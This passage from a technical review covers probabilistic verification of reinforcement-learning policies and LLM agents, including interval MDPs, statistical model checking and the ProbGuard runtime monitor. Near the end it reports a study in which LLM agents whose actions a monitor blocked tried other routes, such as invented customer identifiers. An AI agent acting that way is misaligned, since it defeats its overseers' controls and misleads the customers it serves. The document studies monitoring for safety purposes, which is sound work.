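Most tools for verifying neural networks check only whether any allowed disturbance can change the network's decision in one given situation. For example, they might check whether a robot with an obstacle straight ahead could choose to go forward if each distance reading is slightly off. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this step-wise verification and considers it the most mature part of the field. Only three entries in the survey's table of methods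 deal with more than one step.

If the decision can't change in any reachable state, the induced chain and the whole cost distribution stay the same whatever the opponent does. Policies A and C pass this test for the retry counter because they never use it. (A violates the budget requirement with or without disturbances.) B fails because a false zero changes a tow into a retry. But the test doesn't show whether this raises the probability of overspending to 0.0045 or to 0.025, or whether it matters at all.

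Some methods map the whole region of inputs in which a network makes an unsafe decision. The survey reports that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to do this for an aircraft collision-avoidance network. A sampling method covered 90.5 percent of the region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 percent. Such a map helps engineers decide what to retrain. The size of the region doesn't give the probability of a failure, though, because that depends on how often the policy encounters inputs in the region.

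Marzari and colleagues find no standard benchmarks for longer runs, and they list rare events over long horizons and networks with memory among the open problems. For networks with memory, existing methods tend to include memory states that no actual history could produce, which leads to false alarms. A similar false alarm could occur with policy B if a tool allowed the counter to read 1 before any retry.

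### Dividing continuous inputs into regions

The methods that build an exact induced chain assume a finite number of states, which Gross and Spieker list as a limitation of their tool. Speeds, angles and distances vary continuously, so a tool can't query the network in every state.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) divides the state space into regions and treats each region as a single state. A network that chooses actions at random can give an action different probabilities at different points in a region, so the method calculates lower and upper bounds on each action's probability. These bounds turn the model into an interval MDP, which PRISM solves by robust value iteration. This gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching a failure state within a fixed number of steps.

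The network's last layer gives each action a score z, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities:

p_j = e^(z_j) / Σ_i e^(z_i)

The tool uses a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, to find the lowest and highest score of each action in the region. The whole-number variables indicate which neurons are active. The tool then calculates the highest probability of each action from that action's highest score and the lowest scores of the others.

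Suppose the docking robot's network measures the slope w of the floor, which lies between 0 and 1 and stays the same during a run. When the robot is stuck, the network gives *retry* a score of 1 + w and *tow* a score of 0.5w. The probability of a retry is then 0.73 on a flat floor and 0.82 on the steepest floor. The robot takes *short* first, and its probability of overspending is at most 0.0099 for every slope, so it meets the requirement.

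If all slopes form one region, the score for *retry* lies between 1 and 2 and the score for *tow* between 0 and 0.5. Combining the extremes gives a retry probability between 0.62 and 0.88, although no slope produces either value. The opponent in the interval MDP can also change the probability from one decision to the next. It maximizes the probability of the first two retries and then of a tow, which gives a bound of 0.0134. The tool would therefore fail to confirm a requirement that the robot meets.

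Even exact bounds on the retry probability would not be enough, because an opponent who could vary it between 0.73 and 0.82 would still reach 0.0106. Smaller regions reduce both kinds of error. If the tool divides the slopes into equal slices and treats each separately, it needs 26 slices to bring the bound below 0.01. A policy with a wider margin would need fewer.

(The formula printed in the paper uses 1 minus the lowest score of each competing action, where it should use the lowest score itself. In this example it would give 0.73 as the highest retry probability, well below the true 0.82, so anyone who implements the method should correct it.)

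Bacci and Parker's tool chooses the splits by sampling. It queries the network at 1,000 points in a region, finds the cut that best separates high from low action probabilities, and repeats until the probabilities within each region differ by less than a chosen threshold. The regions can be rectangles, octagons or more general shapes. The tool can also merge a new region into an earlier one that contains it, which saves time but loosens the bound.

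The tests covered three tasks: keeping a ball bouncing with a paddle, keeping a car from hitting the car ahead, and balancing a pole. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons.

| Task | Steps | Settings | Bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, few starting states | 20 | rectangles, merged | 0 | 1 min |
| Ball, more starting states | 20 | rectangles, merged | 0.63 | 30 min |
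| Ball, more starting states | 20 | octagons, merged | 0 | 33 min |
| Car | 7 | rectangles, merged, threshold 0.5 | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Car | 7 | octagons, not merged, threshold 0.33 | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Pole | 6 | rectangles, merged, threshold 0.5 | 0.057 | 71 min |

The second and third rows are for the same policy, which never fails within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 came entirely from using rectangles. For the car, the rectangles accounted for at least 0.59 of the 0.62 bound. The car's true risk could be anywhere from 0 to 0.031, because the method has no matching lower bound. More general shapes did not reliably help, and with merging they gave bounds of about 0.5 for the car.

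The horizons are short, typically the longest that the tool could handle within three hours, and six or seven steps cover only a short drive. Short horizons are less of a problem when the budget is small. After five steps, the docking robot has either docked or accumulated a cost of more than 36, so a five-step analysis is enough to check its requirement.

The method bounds a probability but does not give an expected cost, a CVaR or a distribution. With the accumulated cost as another variable, it could bound the probability of exceeding a budget, one budget at a time. The environments in these tests were deterministic, so all the randomness came from the policies. Bacci and Parker write that the model could easily include other random events, such as a retry that may fail.

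### Distilling a policy into a small model

Dividing the state space requires known equations for the environment. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) instead learn a small model by observing a trained policy. An encoder maps each continuous state to one of finitely many codes. The method also learns transition probabilities and rewards for the codes, and a new policy that takes codes as input and imitates the original. A model checker can then analyse the small model under the new policy.

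The guarantee applies to this distilled policy, so it is the one that has to run on the robot. Two average errors determine how far the small model can be trusted. L_R is the average error in its rewards, and L_P is the average distance between its transition probabilities and the real ones. Both are averages over the states that the distilled policy visits in the long run. With a discount factor γ, which gives less weight to later steps, the average difference in behaviour between the real system and the small model is at most

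(L_R + γ · L_P) / (1 − γ)

The two errors can be estimated from sampled transitions, with a stated confidence.

This bound can be large even when the errors are small. With γ = 0.99 and both errors equal to 0.001, it is 0.199, which is far too large for checking a discounted probability of reaching a hazard against a limit of 0.01. Even if both errors were a hundred times smaller, the bound would be 0.002, a fifth of that limit.

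An average over visited states is also a weak guarantee for rare events. If the policy spends one step in ten thousand in a dangerous situation, the small model can be badly wrong there and still have a small average error. Delgrange and colleagues give a second bound for any two states that share a code, but it divides by the frequency of each state, so it is thousands of times larger for states visited once in ten thousand steps.

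Discounting also causes a problem because later hazards count for less. The slow machine from the section on solvers has a hazard probability of 0.5, but with γ = 0.99 its discounted hazard probability is 0.0097. A tool that compared this discounted figure with a limit of 0.01 would wrongly pass the machine.

Delgrange and colleagues' guarantees therefore cover the expected discounted reward and discounted probabilities of reaching a state. An analyst could run the forward algorithm on the small model to compute a full cost distribution, but the guarantees would not bound how far that distribution is from the real one.

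In experiments by Delgrange and colleagues, distillation was up to 10 times as fast as with an earlier version of the method from 2022. The distilled policies performed as well as the originals and sometimes better, which they attribute to distillation removing some of the original policy's fragility. They also verified time-to-failure properties on the small models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites both versions and is about environments that change over time. In such an environment, the two errors would have to be estimated again after each change, because the old samples no longer describe the system.

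## Sampling runs when the model is too large or unknown

Distilling a policy into a small model gave no bound on the error in the cost distribution. An analyst who can run the real system or a simulator can instead record the costs of many runs. Statistical model checking does this and reports its results with a stated confidence. It doesn't build the state space, so it works for models with billions of states and for continuous inputs. It also works for a controller with a hidden counter, because the controller runs unmodified.

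The policy has to be fixed, and the runs have to be independent and start under the same conditions. For example, a hundred dockings on a battery that is wearing out don't all sample the same distribution, because the battery's condition changes between runs.

Earlier statistical model checkers estimated only probabilities and expected values. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to the whole distribution.

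### One band for the whole distribution

Let F(x) be the true probability that a run costs at most x, and F̂(x) the share of k simulated runs that did. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the largest gap between the two curves. With confidence 1 − δ, they differ at every x by at most

Δ = √( ln(2/δ) / (2k) )

At 95 percent confidence, Δ is 0.136 for 100 runs, 0.043 for 1,000 and 0.01 for 18,445. Halving Δ takes four times as many runs. Δ does not depend on the number of states or the shape of the distribution.

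The edges of this band are also distributions. The optimistic edge is the sample with the highest-cost fraction Δ of runs set to a cost of 0. The pessimistic edge is the sample with the lowest-cost fraction Δ set to an infinite cost, or to the maximum cost if the analyst knows it. If the band is correct, the true distribution lies between these edges, and so the true value of any measure that never falls when costs rise lies between its values at the two edges. Quantiles, CVaR, entropic risk and the mean all have this property, so one sample bounds them all with a joint confidence of 95 percent. Variance does not have this property, and Budde and colleagues leave it to future work.

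They added quantiles and CVaR to the simulator modes and tried it on three benchmarks. The brackets contain the bounds.

| Model | Runs | Mean | 0.3-quantile | Average of the lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupon collector, 17 billion states | 100 | 13.11 (at least 10.08) | 10 (9 to 11) | 8.90 (4.56 to 10.14) |
| Coupon collector, 17 billion states | 1,000 | 12.90 (at least 11.82) | 10 (10 to 11) | 8.71 (7.28 to 9.21) |
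| Leader election, 4,244 states | 100 | 1.17 (at least 0.89) | 1 (1 to 1) | 1.00 (0.55 to 1.00) |
| Embedded system, 8,548 states | 100 | 0.35 (no bounds) | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.20) | – |
| Embedded system, 8,548 states | 1,000 | 0.33 (no bounds) | 0.17 (0.15 to 0.19) | – |

Value iteration on the coupon model would need 136 GB just to store one ordinary floating-point number per state. The simulator needed 100 runs to place the quantile between 9 and 11.

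The 0.55 for leader election is an example of calculating a bound from the band. In the sample, the lowest-cost 30 percent of runs all cost 1. The band's optimistic edge assigns a cost of 0 to a share of 0.136, which leaves 0.164 of the 0.30 at a cost of 1. The bound is therefore 0.164/0.30, or 0.55.

(For the embedded system, the paper prints the mean again as the average of the lowest 30 percent. That can't be right, because the lowest 30 percent of runs cost no more than the quantile.)

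### Quantiles at a jump

More runs narrow the band but don't always narrow the interval for a quantile. Policy B costs 4 with probability 0.9, 14 with probability 0.05 and 36 with probability 0.05, so its VaR at level 0.9 is 4. To prove this from a sample, the analyst would have to show that the probability of a cost of at most 4 is at least 0.9. That probability is exactly 0.9, and the lower edge of a correct band never exceeds the true value. In practice the edge stays slightly below it, so the upper bound on the VaR remains 14 after a million runs.

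This difficulty does not arise at level 0.89. After 73,778 runs, Δ is 0.005. If the band is correct, its lower edge at a cost of 4 is then at least 0.89, so the upper bound is also 4.

Budde and colleagues point out that no sound statistical method can avoid this, because a slight change in the distribution can make a quantile jump. The interval does shrink if the distribution has no jump at the quantile, as in the embedded system, where costs vary continuously.

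### What a guarantee for policy B costs

Suppose the designers can simulate policy B but can't inspect it, and want 95 percent confidence that its cost exceeds 36 with probability at most 0.01. B's cost never exceeds 36, so every run will stay within the budget. With the band, they need Δ at most 0.01, which takes 18,445 runs.

For this single budget, they can also count the runs that exceed it. If the true probability of exceeding the budget were above 0.01, the probability that 299 runs would all stay within it would be less than 0.99^299, which is just under 0.05. So 299 runs within the budget are enough, about one sixtieth of the number required for the band. If each docking takes ten minutes on a real robot, testing takes two days instead of 128.

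The band is loose here because it is equally wide everywhere. After 18,445 runs without overspending, the direct count would bound the probability of overspending by 0.00016, but the band only bounds it by 0.01.

The short test also rejects many policies that meet the requirement. A policy that overspends with probability 0.005, half the permitted figure, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 runs without overspending. Policy A, which violates the requirement, has a 2.3 percent chance of passing.

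Designers who haven't settled on a budget don't necessarily need the band. The highest cost in 299 runs is an upper bound on the VaR at level 0.99 with 95 percent confidence, whatever the distribution. For B, this bound would almost certainly be 36. Verifying ten separate requirements, each with a limit of 0.01, takes only 528 runs for a joint confidence of 95 percent, provided no run violates any of them.

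The wider guarantee is worth the extra runs when people will use the same runs to answer many questions and don't yet know which. With 18,445 runs of B, a hospital could choose the budget and the permitted probability after looking at the results, compare several quantiles, and put a lower bound on the mean, all without lowering the confidence. A simulator that can do a thousand dockings per second would finish in less than 20 seconds, so there would be little reason to use fewer runs. For one fixed requirement on a real robot, the direct count is clearly better.

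### Stopping when the result looks good

These numbers hold if the analyst fixes the number of runs in advance. Suppose the analyst plans 299 runs and sees one late docking. A test that allows one late docking needs 473 runs, so the analyst adds 174 and accepts the policy if none of those is late. A policy just above the limit of 0.01 would then pass up to 7.6 percent of the time, although each test alone keeps this below 5 percent.

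Budde and colleagues describe a procedure that lets the analyst check the band repeatedly and stop early. The checks come after n runs, 4n runs, 9n runs and so on, with allowed error probabilities of δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, which add up to δ. With n = 1,000 and 95 percent confidence, the half-width falls to 0.01 at the seventh check, after 49,000 runs. If the analyst needs that precision, this is more than twice as many runs as a single check with a sample size fixed in advance would require.

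### No upper bound on the expensive tail

Budde and colleagues define CVaR for rewards, where low outcomes are the bad ones. In the benchmarks, the average of the lowest 30 percent has both a lower and an upper bound. For costs, high outcomes are the bad ones, and the band gives no upper bound on their average unless the analyst knows a maximum cost. At the pessimistic edge of the band, a share Δ of runs has infinite cost. These runs belong to the worst 1−α share, so the CVaR at this edge is infinite, however small Δ is.

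A better method wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose policy B's robot breaks down with probability 0.00001, at a cost of 10 million. A sample of 18,445 runs has an 83 percent chance of containing no breakdown, and it then looks just like a sample from the original B. The CVaR at level 0.99 is 36 for the original and about 10,036 for the robot that can break down, and the second value grows without limit as the breakdown cost rises. The mean also grows without limit, which is why the benchmarks show only lower bounds for it.

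Entropic risk depends on the direction in the same way. The paper's version averages e^(−γX), which lies between 0 and 1, so moving a share Δ of the runs changes that average by at most Δ. The version for costs averages e^(θX), which has no upper limit.

The sample still gives a lower bound on a policy's CVaR, so it can show that the CVaR is too high but not that it is low enough. If the sampled shares for policy A matched the true probabilities and Δ were 0.01, the bound at level 0.9 would be 18.75, while the true CVaR is 24.

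If the maximum cost is known, both bounds are finite. For B at level 0.9 and the same Δ, the pessimistic edge moves one percent of the runs to the maximum. If the designers know that B can't cost more than 36, the worst tenth consists of 6 percent at 36 and 4 percent at 14, so the upper bound is 27.2, against a true value of 25. If they know only that the battery runs out at 1,000, the upper bound is 123.6, and getting it to within about 1 of the true value would take 184 million runs.

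A budget requirement is much easier to test by sampling, because a run that exceeds the budget of 36 counts the same whether it costs 37 or 10 million. But the band gives a finite upper bound on VaR only at levels up to 1 − Δ. This limit is 0.864 for 100 runs and 0.957 for 1,000, so the small samples in the benchmarks would not have been enough for the levels that safety requirements use.

### Learning a Markov chain from recorded behaviour

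Counting whole runs gives probabilities for a system at its start. An operator watching a run in progress wants to know how likely it is to go wrong from its current state. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates this probability for language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses the actions, by learning a Markov chain from recordings of their behaviour.

Experts first choose a few yes-or-no properties that matter for safety. For a household robot, these could be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each possible combination of answers is a state of the chain, and the experts rule out impossible states and transitions. ProbGuard then counts transitions in the recordings. If n(s) is the number of recorded steps out of s, n(s, s′) the number that led to s′, and m(s) the number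 of transitions the experts consider possible, the estimate is

P̂(s, s′) = (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + m(s))

The added 1 keeps a possible transition from getting probability 0 just because it doesn't appear in the recordings. For example, there is a 0.04 probability that 30 recordings of the docking robot after *short* contain no case of it getting stuck. Plain frequencies would then give getting stuck probability 0, whereas the formula would give it 1/32. With so few recordings, the formula would also give 1/32 to an unseen event that happens once in a million runs.

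For each state of the learned chain, PRISM computes the probability that the agent will stay safe. While the agent works, ProbGuard looks up the probability for the agent's current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold θ. ProbGuard can stop the agent or add a warning to the prompt so that the language model can choose a different action.

### How many recordings the guarantee needs

This is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the recordings, the learned chain's probability of reaching an unsafe state is within ε of the true one. The proof requires enough visits to every state to make all the transition probabilities accurate. It then multiplies their error by a factor B, which measures how strongly such errors affect the probability of reaching an unsafe state. For the slow machine from the section on solvers, the error in the hazard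 probability was 5,000 times the error in the transition probabilities.

The required number of visits grows with the square of B. For ε = 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, Wang and colleagues calculate that household agents need between 530 and 100,000 recordings. The bound is useless for self-driving cars, where B is between 10 million and 100 million because a car stays in the same abstract state for thousands of steps at a time. Wang and colleagues therefore use plain frequencies for the cars. This method needs 185 to 1,016 recordings, but its guarantee covers only the one probability being checked.

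The lower figure of 185 is also the number of runs needed, by Hoeffding's inequality, to estimate a single probability to within 0.1 by counting. Estimating the risk at the start of a run with the learned chain therefore takes at least as many runs as counting unsafe ones, but the chain also estimates the risk from every later state. An error of 0.1 is ten times the docking robot's limit.

### Tests on simulated cars and household robots

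Wang and colleagues used 30 recordings per driving scenario or household task, fewer than any of these bounds require, so the results test the monitor without the guarantee. The driving software, Apollo, combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. In seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, ProbGuard always warned beforehand:

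| Threshold θ | Shortest warning | Median | Longest | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The warning of almost 39 seconds comes from a setting that also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At the setting without false alarms, three of the seven warnings gave less than a second's notice. One gave 0.01 seconds, less than the time the monitor takes to run (about 0.1 seconds). REDriver, an earlier monitor, warned sooner at its strictest setting in three scenarios and later in two. The safe drives covered only six scenarios. Even if each counts as an independent test, seeing no false alarms in six tests is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 39 percent.

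The household agent used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so its error rates don't describe current agents.

| Monitor | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stops the agent, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stops the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stops the agent, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| stops the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| adds a warning, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

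Adding a warning looks like the best compromise. It led to fewer unsafe outcomes than stopping the agent at θ = 0.5, and the agent completed more tasks, but one run in seven was still unsafe. Stopping the agent at the first sign of risk is safe mainly because the agent then does very little.

### What the learned chain assumes

The guarantee covers errors from having too few recordings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover errors from a poor choice of properties. It also assumes that the agent's next state depends only on the current combination of answers.

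Leaving out policy B's counter causes the same kind of error here as in the induced chain. A chain learned from B's recordings without the counter gives a probability of 0.011 that the robot is still stuck after two attempts to free it. Under B this never happens, because the second attempt is a tow. Even a million recordings would only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong figure. A language-model agent usually keeps its earlier steps in the prompt, so a handful of yes-or-no answers is likely to leave out something that affects its next action.

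The agent must also keep behaving as it did in the recordings. ProbGuard makes the recordings before deployment and doesn't update the chain afterwards. If the provider replaces the language model, or someone edits the prompt or gives the agent different kinds of tasks, the chain no longer describes the agent in use. The monitor's warnings also change the agent's behaviour, and recordings of an agent that never received a warning can't show how likely it is to stay safe after one.

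*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a study of customer-service agents, suggests how large such a change can be. In the study, a monitor blocked up to 94 percent of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of the tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents tried others, such as using invented customer identifiers.

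### How much probabilistic verification of agents exists

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents, and only ProbGuard used a probabilistic method. A later check of their search found ten relevant studies that they had missed, including AgentGuard, which learns an MDP while the agent runs and checks it with probabilistic model checking, and ShieldAgent, which weighs its safety rules by probability. The review also omits the work by Gross and colleagues that used Storm to check language models as policies. Even with these, probabilistic verification is a small part of the field, although the same prompt can lead an agent to different actions.

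The review rates the evidence that probabilistic monitoring gives early warnings without false alarms as "Very Low", the lowest of its four grades. This grade means that larger studies would probably find substantially different figures. The review gives it to seven of the field's nine main claims. The grade seems right for ProbGuard, whose warning times come from one study with seven violation scenarios.

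The same review nevertheless recommends probabilistic monitoring for driving, medicine and finance, partly because of its "PAC-style accuracy bounds", which ProbGuard did not meet in its tests. It also misreports the household agent's task completion rate as 80.4 percent. With the monitor, the agent completed 47.74 percent of its tasks, which is 80.4 percent of what it completed without one.
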